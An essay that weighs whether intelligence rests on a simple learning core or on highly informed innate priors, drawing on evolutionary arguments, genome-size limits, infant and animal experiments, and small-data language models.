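The complaint is too strong for results about typical instances. Cryptographers choose key lengths for particular attackers, and as far as anyone knows, a 128-bit key is secure against any computer that could be built. UCRL2's regret bound has an explicit constant, so we can calculate when the bound becomes informative. A useful version of the equivalence needs numbers like these.

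In 2018, Kosoy argued for a coarse measure of performance, accurate only up to a polynomial in running time and up to logarithmic factors in regret. She expected only a small number of the innovations behind intelligence to matter by this measure. The rest would make an agent more efficient without changing what it can do in principle. The measure is reasonable for studying the basic structure of a learner, but it cannot establish that a page of code would become intelligent within any particular time.

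A version with fixed limits avoids the problem. It uses an ordinary programming language and limits the computing time per step, the amount of experience and the acceptable regret. A prior counts as short if it has at most, say, 100,000 bits. A short prior is then enough if, within these limits, some fast learner does well in every environment that satisfies a short assumption, and the real world, or a good enough approximation to it, is one of those environments. If a fast learner only has low average regret under a short prior, its success in the real world also depends on the prior giving almost no weight to the environments where it fails, and on the real world being typical under that prior.

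If a short algorithm did well in the real world within the limits, a short prior would be enough, because the environments where the algorithm does well would form a class with a short description. Finding a short algorithm that became a powerful agent would therefore show that highly informed priors are unnecessary. But a short prior may still require a long algorithm, as it does for the factors in pi, so a powerful agent with a long initial algorithm would not show that highly informed priors are necessary. The extra length might consist of stored computation or clumsy design.

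## Does human success outside the ancestral environment point to a simple core?

Humans evolved as foragers in small groups, and with much the same brains they have since proved theorems, run stock exchanges and landed on the moon. In 2018 Kosoy took this as evidence that strong AI could have a simple algorithm. The argument would be valuable if it worked, because nobody can write such an algorithm down and nobody has a strong feasibility result that covers the real world.

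Kosoy compared two views of intelligence. On the simple-core view (her View A), one simple mathematical algorithm can solve every problem in some very broad natural domain. On the many-tricks view (her View B), intelligence is a large collection of unrelated algorithms fitted to individual problems and produced only by fairly crude trial and error.

Evolution worked by trial and error on the problems of ancestral life, such as finding food and dealing with neighbours. If the many-tricks view is right, the resulting algorithm should solve those problems and almost no others. Kosoy estimated that it would be about as likely as a completely random algorithm to solve a much larger set as well. If the simple-core view is right, trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding the core, because simple algorithms come up more often than complicated ones. The core would also solve the other problems.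 A moon landing is therefore unsurprising if the simple-core view is right, but very surprising otherwise.

### How much depends on the tricks being unrelated

Made-up numbers can illustrate where the argument gets its force. Suppose a moon landing requires solving 20 kinds of problem that no forager ever met, such as algebra, metallurgy and orbital mechanics. On the simple-core view, assume the landing has a probability of 0.1, since evolution might have missed the core, and a species that has it might never build a rocket. On the many-tricks view, the landing happens only if tricks that evolved for foraging also solve all 20 kinds. The table assumes that the tricks have the same chance of solving each kind, independently of the others.

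| Chance of solving each new kind of problem | Probability of a landing on the many-tricks view | How strongly a landing favours the simple core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in a million | 100,000 to 1 |
| 0.7 | About 1 in 1,250 | 125 to 1 |
| 0.9 | About 1 in 8 | 0.8 to 1 |

Someone might start out thinking the many-tricks view is 100 times as likely as the simple-core view. If the first row is right, the landing should leave them favouring the simple core by 1,000 to 1. If the last row is right, the landing should hardly change their mind.

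Kosoy's estimate is far more extreme than the one in the first row, because a random algorithm would almost never solve even one of these problems. Her estimate depends on describing the tricks as unrelated algorithms that each fit one problem. But if a trick that evolved for one problem often helps with others, people could have reached the moon without a simple core.

The case for a simple core also depends on the core being shorter than the shortest set of tricks that can keep a forager alive. Suppose that trial and error draws programs at random, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being drawn. If the core takes 300 bits and the set of tricks takes 320, the core is about a million times as likely to come up. If the set takes only 280 bits, it is about a million times as likely to come up as the core.

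A simple core and a set of tricks are both too long to find by blind search, so evolution would have had to build either one in stages that were each useful. A set of tricks can easily grow this way because each trick is useful by itself. Half of a general algorithm may be useless, so Kosoy's argument also requires that simpler versions of the core were useful.

### Kludges, body plans and hands

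A commenter under Kosoy's essay thought human success was evidence for kludges rather than a simple core, because the human brain looks like a huge kludge of rules of thumb produced by trial and error. Kosoy agreed that trial and error designed the brain, but replied that nobody really knows how it works. Kosoy suggested that it might contain a simple mathematical core, inefficient, full of bugs and surrounded by a lot of old code, and that this core might still be what makes human intelligence so broadly applicable.

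If Kosoy is right about the old code, a human's initial algorithm may be very long, which changes what human success can establish. The claim becomes that a much shorter program would have been enough, and nobody has observed such a program.

Another reply in the discussion proposed a middle view, that intelligence is a large collection of innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. It compared the mind with the body. People can handle an enormous variety of objects because the body has many features that are each useful for many things, not because of a single principle or a separate device for each task. The last row of the table roughly corresponds to this view.

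Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core, consisting of a spine, two jointed arms, two jointed legs, and hands with fingers. She thought this was probably enough to do almost every physical task that people can, at least in some fashion. The remaining details make the body more efficient or deal with the properties of muscle and other tissue, much as a mind must suit its hardware and senses. She found the middle view plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter by her coarse measure, which ignores polynomial differences in running time.

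By that measure, an animal that takes an hour to recognise a lion is almost as good as one that takes a tenth of a second. But natural selection would favour the faster animal, and an engineer with a fixed budget would also have to take the difference into account. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether it has a simple core.

According to *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, the biologist Eva Jablonka argued that a hand is a much better metaphor than a Swiss army knife for what is special about humans. The Swiss army knife is the usual image for Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's view in evolutionary psychology that the mind is a set of special-purpose modules, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem in the Pleistocene. The paper introduces research that emphasises adaptations with many uses, including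 a better understanding of physical causes, finer control of movement guided by sight, and a longer childhood with more parental care.

The moon landing may be evidence that human abilities are broad without being evidence that they have a short description. Similarly, hands evolved for gripping branches and stones but can also play the piano, and people don't take this as evidence for a simple mathematical theory of hands.

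### The same physics on the moon

The moon also has much in common with the ancestral environment. Objects there still exist when nobody is looking at them, and a rock still moves when someone pushes it. A brain with thousands of built-in facts about objects, space and other people could use nearly all of them on a space mission. Human success in new places is therefore compatible with a highly informed prior, as long as the built-in facts hold everywhere.

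Kosoy's own account of the evolved prior allows for some of this. She expected evolution to produce a good lossy compression of physics, one that keeps the main patterns and drops the finer detail, as a JPEG file does with a photograph. By physics she meant the patterns in the universe that a mind with our limited computing power can describe. These presumably include falling stones and solid surfaces but not the full behaviour of every atom.

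Such a prior has to be accurate as well as short enough for evolution to find. Kosoy measures accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of extra bits of log loss from predicting with the prior instead of the true probabilities. The prior must also be approximately learnable, because otherwise an animal could not turn good predictions into good actions.

The simple-core view therefore doesn't require a blank slate, and the dispute is about how much physics evolution built in. A general rule, such as that most effects stay local, can be stated in one line, while rules for how cloth folds, water pours and animals move would take far more. We can't infer from the moon landing which kind of rule the brain contains, because both kinds still apply on the moon, with some adjustment for its weaker gravity.

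Some of what people expect about motion fails in space. In June 1965 the astronaut James McDivitt tried to fly Gemini 4 towards its spent rocket stage by pointing at it and firing the thrusters. The stage drew further away, because speeding up lifts a spacecraft into a higher orbit, where it takes longer to go round the Earth. Astronauts learned to meet other craft by following manoeuvres that engineers had calculated. Built-in knowledge can't explain that success, because it led to the wrong action and people had to learn orbital mechanics instead.

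### Who did the learning?

Isaac Newton worked out the basis of orbital mechanics in the seventeenth century, and NASA's engineers learned it from teachers and books. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time nobody wrote down an equation. The Moon landings may therefore be better evidence about accumulated culture than about the algorithm in any one person's head.

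The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with stories of stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began gathering and grinding it themselves. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that makes it safer to eat, but the explorers left out some of the steps. They ate large amounts and wasted away, probably in part because of the enzyme. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

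The explorers had the same kind of brain as their hosts and a strong motive to find the answer, but they had only a few weeks. A traditional recipe can include steps whose purpose no one can see, so learners benefit from copying all of them. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* reviews evidence that humans are predisposed to do this. Infants, for example, readily copy an adult who taps a box before opening it, even when the tapping makes no difference.

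In 2007, Esther Herrmann and co-authors tested whether young children are generally cleverer than apes or mainly better at dealing with other people. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone, following a person's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

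| Group | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The result fits the idea that humans start with a special talent for learning from others, rather than with much better general reasoning. But other primatologists objected that all the experimenters were human, which could put apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks, and that the children had a parent with them. The tasks also measured only what the children could already do at that age, and how much a child can go on to learn matters more here.

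Culture weakens the moon argument because trial and error did not stop when people left the ancestral environment. Each generation tries new things and copies what works, so a society can accumulate many tricks for problems that played no part in human evolution. A species that copies well might therefore reach the moon eventually even if the many-tricks view is right.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people also get some of their mechanisms for thinking from culture. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, she argues that babies are born only with behavioural tendencies slightly different from those of other primates, and develop specialised abilities for language and for understanding other minds using a great deal of information from their surroundings. Many researchers assume instead that people need an innate ability to imitate, or to understand other minds, before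 culture can begin. If Heyes is right, a newborn's prior contains little about the many specialised abilities an adult has.

Defenders of a simple core can reply that someone had to discover what everyone else copied. Copying also requires a powerful learner. A child from a community without writing can learn algebra at school, though its ancestors did nothing like it, while chimpanzees raised in human homes do not. Kosoy herself pointed out that people acquire earlier generations' knowledge far more easily than they could rediscover it. The simple core could then be an algorithm for learning from others and occasionally improving on what they know.

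Culture limits what the human case implies for AI. A newborn with a short prior can become an engineer because its society supplies the missing information, but it would not become one alone on an island. An AI that starts with a short algorithm may likewise need something like a library, or as much experience as many generations of humans had.

### Failures that nobody counts

Lists of human achievements leave out what people tried and failed to do, and what they never thought of trying. Hardly anyone could learn to recognise cats from printed lists of pixel values, although the lists contain the same information as the pictures. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and co-authors had people guess the next word or word fragment in ordinary web text, and even quite small language models did better than the people. If the "very broad natural domain" in the simple-core view is just whatever humans turned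 out to be good at, their success across it is unsurprising whether or not there is a simple core.

Kosoy could answer that the pixel lists test the eyes more than the learning algorithm, since a mind has to suit its input channels. Her argument needs only that humans succeed at far more than selection for foraging would explain. They don't have to succeed at everything, which no fast learner can do if one-way functions exist. Reading is one good example. Most children learn to read if taught, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old and few people could read for most of that time, so evolution had little chance to adapt the brain to it.

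To test these views fairly, researchers would have to choose the tasks before anyone knew how well people do at them. The middle view predicts that people do steadily worse as tasks become less like those of ancestral life. The simple-core view predicts that people can still learn such tasks, perhaps slowly. Researchers can't tell which prediction is right from famous successes picked afterwards.

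The failures of other species also go uncounted. If trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding the core, it is odd that only one of the millions of species that evolved has built a rocket. Perhaps crows and dolphins have some version of the core but lack hands, or a language in which to store what they learn, but then the core is only one of several things a species needs to succeed as humans have. Human success is also weaker evidence for a simple core than it seems, because only an unusually successful species would be discussing the question. People would be looking back on a success even if each species had only a tiny chance of it.

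### What evolution leaves to learning

Another approach is to simulate an evolving population of learners and measure how much knowledge ends up in the genes. The classic example is a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each of its 1,000 agents had 20 connections that could be on or off, and only one of the roughly one million combinations brought any benefit. A gene could fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it undecided. In the first generation, about half of the genes were undecided, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong.

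During its life, an agent tried up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections. The sooner it found the right combination, the more offspring it was likely to have. If the genes had fixed every connection, an agent with 19 right would have done no better than one with none right, so selection could not have favored any agent until one was born with all 20. Learning gave an advantage to agents that were nearly right. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning within a lifetime on the course of evolution.

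The wrong genes soon disappeared, but nearly half of the genes were still undecided after 50 generations. One reason is that genetically fixing the last few connections gives little advantage, since an agent with three undecided connections needs only about eight of its 1,000 tries to get them right. Inman Harvey showed in 1993 that chance also played a part, because a small population can lose useful genes by bad luck.

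Later work applied the idea to larger neural networks. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Chrisantha Fernando and co-authors evolved the starting weights of networks and the settings of their learning algorithm. In one type of task, a network had to fit a whole sine wave from a few points, with a different wave each time. The evolved networks learned new waves quickly, and the results were competitive with MAML, a method that finds good starting weights by gradient descent. The genome came to encode what the tasks had in common, while each network learned the details of its own task. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) also combines evolution, by a genetic algorithm, with learning, by gradient descent, in separate steps. It reports large gains in learning speed.

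These experiments support the idea that evolution produces good learners, but they don't show that it finds a simple core. The evolved bias fits the kinds of task the networks evolved on. To test for a core, researchers would have to evolve networks on one kind of task and see whether they learn quickly on very different kinds. The genome in such models can also specify the starting weights directly, so the prior doesn't have to be short.

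In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer proposes letting simulated evolution select between built-in knowledge and general learning. Engineers usually start a network with random weights and train it on enormous amounts of data. Grimmer objects that this assumes general learning is the better strategy, so these networks' success is not a fair test of how human minds work.

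His contribution is a mathematical derivation. He proves that a line of descendants under mutation and selection moves through the space of possible designs like a noisy version of gradient ascent, the method that repeatedly takes a small step uphill. The height of the landscape is the logarithm of fitness. He then assumes that a child faces a series of tasks and that each failure may kill it. The chance of surviving childhood is the product of the chances of surviving each task, so its logarithm is a sum:

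log fitness = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + …,

where θₙ stands for the state of the child's brain after n steps of learning and L is the logarithm of its chance of surviving the next task. This sum is also the goal of MAML++, a later version of MAML that scores a network on its whole course of learning and not just on its final performance.

Under the formula, both knowledge at birth and fast learning improve survival. Suppose that childhood consists of 100 tasks. A child with good instincts that never learns has a 99% chance of surviving each task, and so a 37% chance of growing up. A fast learner has a 95% chance of surviving each of the first ten tasks and a 99.9% chance of surviving each later one, and so a 55% chance of growing up. If it needs 30 tasks instead of ten to reach the higher rate, its chance of growing up falls to 20%, well below that of the child with instincts. With these made-up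 numbers, a few dangerous tasks can decide which strategy evolves.

The derivation does not settle the choice between the two strategies, which depends on the environment. Grimmer estimates how much experience evolution had to work with. At 20,000 words a day, an unbroken line of parents and children would have heard about 730 billion words in 100,000 years, more than the roughly 300 billion word fragments used to train GPT-3. But most of this information could never have been encoded in the genes, because selection acts only on who survives and reproduces, and 100,000 years is only about 4,000 generations. If half of the children in each generation die, selection adds roughly one bit of information per generation by the simplest estimate, although sexual reproduction may allow considerably more.

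Culture changes what evolution builds in. In a 2016 model by Bill Thompson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith, there are two types of language, and genes determine how strongly a learner prefers one of them. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes two runs of the model. One population started with no preference, while everyone in the other could learn only Type 1. In both runs, the first generation heard slightly more of Type 1 than of Type 2. Both populations ended up with a very weak innate preference for Type 1, yet almost everyone spoke a Type 1 language.

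A weak preference can have this effect because it acts in every generation. Suppose that what a child hears points clearly to its parent's type 78% of the time, to the wrong type 2% of the time, and equally to both types 20% of the time. If children choose the type they consider more probable, a preference for Type 1 decides the ambiguous cases, whether it is weak or strong. If half of the population speaks Type 1 at first, 89% speak it after ten generations and about 92% in the long run. A stronger preference produces the same result as long as clear evidence still overrides it, so selection does not favour a stronger preference.

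This is a reason to be careful about inferring innate knowledge from human behaviour. Almost everyone in the model speaks the same type of language, as if they had a detailed inborn rule, but their genes contain only a slight preference. The result does depend on how people learn. Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that if learners instead choose each type with the probability they assign to it, the mix of languages comes to match the innate preference. With a 51% preference for Type 1, about 51% of the population would end up speaking it.

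Language also suits weak preferences, because a population can use almost any convention that its members share. A slight preference for avoiding cliff edges would help much less, because a child who needs several lessons may not survive the first.

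## How much knowledge is built into the human brain?

Any knowledge that evolution gave the human brain has to pass through the genome, which is too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the genome's size with the information such a list would need. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10^14 connections would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

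The genomes of very small animals are large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of all their possible connections would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. The genomes of larger animals are too small for such a list, so they have to contain rules for wiring the brain instead. A rule can be as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which is enough to wire a grid of any size.

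The genome limits the description length of a newborn's brain. If we ignore random variation and contributions from the egg cell and womb, a human's initial algorithm takes at most about six billion bits to describe. The connections in an adult's brain can hold far more information, and anything beyond what the genome supplies must come from experience or chance.

This limit still allows for a highly informed prior. Natural selection appears to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, or 600 million bits, and much of that concerns the rest of the body. But if just 1% of those bits encoded facts about the world, the prior would take six million bits, as much as a long novel. That is 60 times the generous limit of 100,000 bits suggested earlier for a short prior, and a strong feasibility result might rely on an assumption of only a few thousand bits.

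Evolution has had time to accumulate six million bits. At the earlier estimate of one bit per generation, that would take six million generations, and vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years. Evolution has had much less time to add knowledge found only in humans. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees perhaps seven million years ago, or about 300,000 generations, and selection in that time also changed our posture, diet and immune system. We would therefore share most of any large built-in prior with other animals. Zador likewise suspects that language and reasoning were fairly easy to add to the foundation that older brains provided.

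### How much skill fits into a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested with artificial networks how much ability a small genome can hold. In one experiment, a large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers had to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network acted as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a ten-digit binary label, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. It was far too small to memorise every connection, so it had to find rules. The two networks took turns:

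1. The large network trained briefly on the digits.
2. The small network learned to reproduce the large network's connections as closely as it could.
3. The small network generated a new set of connections, and the large network started the next round from these.

After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues measured how well a newly generated network performed before any training of its own. They did the same for a network that sorts colour photographs into ten categories. Guessing would give 10% accuracy in both tasks.

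| Task | Size of the large network relative to its genome | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The genome that gave 94% accuracy on digits had 1,973 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is about 63,000 bits, so six million bits could hold about 95 skills of this size.

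The built-in skill gave the networks a better start on photographs but didn't make them learn faster. They improved along the same curve as networks that had started from random connections. Whether the skill helped with a new task depended on how general it was. Built-in knowledge of digits made networks slightly slower than random ones at learning to recognise clothes, but with built-in knowledge of photographs, they learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features, while the last layers hindered learning.

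These experiments show what a small genome can hold, but they don't tell us what evolution put into ours. The method is also more powerful than evolution in one respect, because whatever the large network learns goes directly back into its genome.

Some animals inherit very specific knowledge. Zador gives the example of deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases, animals inherit only a framework for learning. When a young rat first leaves the nest, cells in its hippocampus immediately begin to form a map, each cell becoming active in a particular place. The rat is born ready to make such maps, but it has to learn each one.

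### What infants expect

Experiments with human infants are harder to interpret. Many of them test the theory of core knowledge, whose best-known proponent is the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, the theory's strongest version is that infants have distinct systems for thinking about physics, psychology, number and space. They expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and they expect people to pursue goals efficiently.

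Infants can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes the usual method. A researcher shows an infant one scene until the infant loses interest, then a second scene that differs in a specific way, such as a solid object seeming to pass through another. If the infant looks longer at the new scene, it has noticed the difference.

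Some of these abilities appear very early. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* cites evidence that infants a few hours old prefer to look at groups of objects whose number matches the number of sounds they hear. Sceptics reply that powerful learning can also begin soon after birth, as *Is Empiricism Innate?* points out. Newborns have had little time to learn about number, but a five-month-old has watched the world for over a thousand hours, so a finding at that age is much weaker evidence of built-in knowledge.

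A famous finding about social knowledge has not held up well. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 26 out of 28 infants reached for the helper. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the study using animated characters, with advice from Hamlin. Only 16 out of 32 infants chose the helper.

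Lucca, Yuen and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2024). They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and could use the results of 567. In the social version, 49.3% preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither result differed significantly from chance. With so many infants, a preference as strong as the one found in 2007 would have been obvious. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

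The method might also be at fault. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of such joint studies and think it is hard to tell whether the infants lack the preference, the hill scene fails to reveal it, or the pandemic affected the results. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference, using a scene with a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. But an eleven-month-old has had almost a year to learn that helpful people are worth watching.

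Other findings have survived large replications. In 67 laboratories, infants on average preferred the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with babies, although the results varied widely between laboratories. The recordings were in North American English, and infants growing up with that kind of English had the strongest preference, so experience affects even this preference, which is one of the most reliable findings about infants. McMillan and colleagues also warn that nobody knows exactly what longer looking means, since it could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

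### Chicks in artificial worlds

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, which they cannot do with a human infant. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone between screens that displayed a virtual room. Chicks become attached to the first moving thing they see, so each chick tried to stay near the single object in its room.

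For the first four days, the eight chicks never saw the object hidden. In the tests that followed, it moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding it in the first minute. In a harder test, a screen moved in front of the object, and the two then moved to one side together, with the object still hidden. Seven of the eight chicks went to where the object was. The chicks behaved as if hidden objects continue to exist, though they had never seen an object disappear and return.

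In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times. When the object then stayed hidden, all four looked for it behind the screen where it had disappeared, just as four chicks from a normal world did.

A Bayesian learner would need an extremely strong prior to resist this much evidence. Suppose it assumes that its eyes are wrong 1% of the time. Each reappearance on the wrong side then favours teleportation by 99 to 1, and 1,000 of them favour it by about 2^6600 to 1. The learner could still reject teleportation only if it had given it a prior probability below 2^−6600 or left it out of its hypothesis class. Wood and colleagues suggest another explanation, that this part of the brain stops learning after an early critical period. The chicks in the second experiment may also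 have simply gone to where they had last seen the object, without expecting anything. Eight chicks are also a small sample, although each completed many trials.

Even a firm belief in object permanence may not need many bits in the genome. Before birth, waves of activity pass across the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. The brain's learning rule strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession. Wood and colleagues propose that the waves and this learning rule could together teach the brain to expect continuous objects before it sees any. The genome would then have to specify only how to produce the waves and how to learn from them. Experience after hatching also matters, because chicks that see objects jump from place to place in full view develop an impaired sense of object permanence.

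The same research group tested whether a general learning algorithm could acquire another of the chicks' abilities. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used data from chicks that had spent their first week seeing a single object from only a 60-degree range of angles. The chicks could later recognise the object from 11 other ranges of angles. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, sent a virtual chick through it, and trained networks on the 80,000 images its camera recorded.

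Most of these networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They have no built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. Their main training objective was to give similar internal descriptions to images less than about a third of a second apart. To test them, Pandey and colleagues added a simple classifier that used each network's descriptions to learn to tell two objects apart. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better when the classifier had labelled examples from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and about as well when it had examples from only one.

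The training objective assumes only that what you see now is probably what you saw a moment ago. That assumption was enough for the models to learn to recognise an object from new angles. Convolutional networks, whose wiring also assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, scored 7.3% higher than the best transformers, so some extra built-in knowledge may have helped.

The comparison has limits. The classifier learned from labels, which chicks don't get, though a version without labels also did better than chance. The networks received their images passively, while a chick chooses where to look. The networks also went through the images 100 times. Pandey and colleagues argue that chicks have plenty of data too, since a brain that learns ten times a second for half the day processes about 430,000 images on its first day. Their experiment did not test whether transformers learn to expect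 hidden objects to persist, or whether they would keep that expectation in a world that contradicts it. A follow-up, *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), extends the comparison to the time before birth.

### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

If the brain contained detailed knowledge about sight in one area and about sound in another, the two areas should not be interchangeable. Mriganka Sur and his collaborators tested this with ferrets, which are born so early in development that fibres from the eye can still grow to new targets. The researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory relay station on one side of a newborn's brain. Fibres from the eye grew into the relay station instead, and the auditory cortex on that side received signals from the eye for the rest of the animal's life.

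In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that cells in the rewired cortex responded to lines at particular angles. The cells formed a map of these angles like the one in normal visual cortex, but less orderly. That year, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what such ferrets perceive. They trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light, showing the light only to the normal side of the brain. When they showed the light only to the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light, so they evidently saw the light instead of hearing it.

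These results suggest that much of the difference between visual and auditory cortex comes from the input. Zador points out that the wiring of the two areas is quite similar in normal animals. Researchers have long speculated that the whole neocortex consists of copies of one basic circuit with small variations. If so, the genome can describe a great deal of cortex briefly, since it needs to specify the circuit only once.

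But the rewired ferrets kept their evolved eyes and cortical learning rules, either of which could contain knowledge about the visual world. The less orderly map also suggests that the auditory cortex was not a perfect substitute. And the experiment exchanged one sense for another, so it provides little evidence about whether any piece of cortex could learn language or planning.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, make a broader case for general learning. They argue that the brain uses its more than 100 trillion adjustable synapses to fit its experience by brute force, without having to discover the simple rules behind it. Such a learner does well on anything that resembles what it has seen often, and badly on anything else. Their main example is a network that recognises faces almost perfectly after training on 200 million pictures of eight million people. If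 its training left out East Asian faces, it would have trouble with them, as people often do with faces from groups they rarely meet. People know only about 5,000 faces, and Hasson and colleagues predict that a network trained on that many would perform more like a person.

This account explains how the brain could acquire knowledge that doesn't come from the genome. It also requires dense experience, which a newborn doesn't have. Infants discriminate between faces soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them, so primates seem to have evolved at least a tendency to look at faces.

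### The brain's place for reading

In nearly all skilled readers, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. It lies in almost the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese, even though evolution had little chance to prepare the brain for reading. If any part of the cortex could learn anything, the area's location should vary much more from person to person.

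Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explained this in 2007 with a theory they called neuronal recycling. Evolution gave this region properties that suit reading, although it did not evolve for that purpose. The region handles fine detail at the centre of the visual field, responds to the corners and junctions where lines meet, and is well connected to the language areas. When a child learns to read, the region begins to process words as well, and some of its earlier functions may move elsewhere.

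The theory also predicts that the older function will leave traces. An animal's left and right profiles are roughly mirror images, so the visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same thing. This helps in recognizing animals but not in telling b from d, and many children confuse such letters when they start to read. Cultures may also have adapted their writing to the brain. In 2006, Mark Changizi and co-authors found that the shapes of written characters across many writing systems resemble the line junctions common in natural scenes.

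Both sides of the dispute can use this evidence. A brain region acquired a skill that no ancestor needed, which requires a flexible learner. But its inherited connections and older visual function made it suitable for that skill. This built-in bias is quite general, since it concerns lines, fine detail and a link to language, and includes nothing about letters. A short description of the bias could be enough, with a few years at school supplying the rest.

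### A video game without familiar cues

Adults use what they already know to learn new tasks, and a 2018 study by Rachit Dubey and co-authors measured how much this matters. They designed a simple video game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids dangerous objects and collects a key to reach the goal, then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rules and reward. An ideal learner with no expectations about pictures would find the versions equally hard.

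People finished the original game in about two minutes. They took about four minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the meaningful pictures, so that nothing looked like a key or a ladder, and about six when the pictures were misleading, such as a dangerous object that looked like a treat. They needed more than 20 minutes when almost all the cues were hidden, including which parts of the screen were objects and which objects were alike.

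Removing the meaning from the pictures hardly affected a reinforcement learning agent that started without such knowledge. The agent already had to learn by trial and error what a person could guess at a glance.

The study is good evidence that adults rely on informed priors, because only their expectations about the pictures could explain the difference in play times. But the players had decades of experience with the world, and many had played similar games. They had to learn, for example, that a key opens a door. In Bayesian learning, what someone believes after one task becomes the prior for the next, so an adult can have a highly informed prior without being born with one.

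Dubey and co-authors noticed that the most useful expectations were also the ones children acquire earliest. Dividing a scene into objects, and expecting things that look alike to behave alike, helped more than knowing what a ladder is for. This fits the idea that most of the benefit of prior knowledge comes from a few general assumptions. But an expectation can appear early because it is innate or because the evidence for it is everywhere, and the results from the game can't show which.

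### Models that learn from a child's data

Another way to find out how much must be built in is to give a general learning algorithm about as much data as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, does this for language. Competitors may train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by age 13, while large commercial models train on many trillions. A smaller category allows only 10 million.

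GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won the second round in 2024. One test presents pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar, and the model chooses correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT chose correctly about 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and about 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. Because the model had no built-in rules of grammar, much of what it learned must have been available in the text. This weakens the old argument that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate knowledge of grammar.

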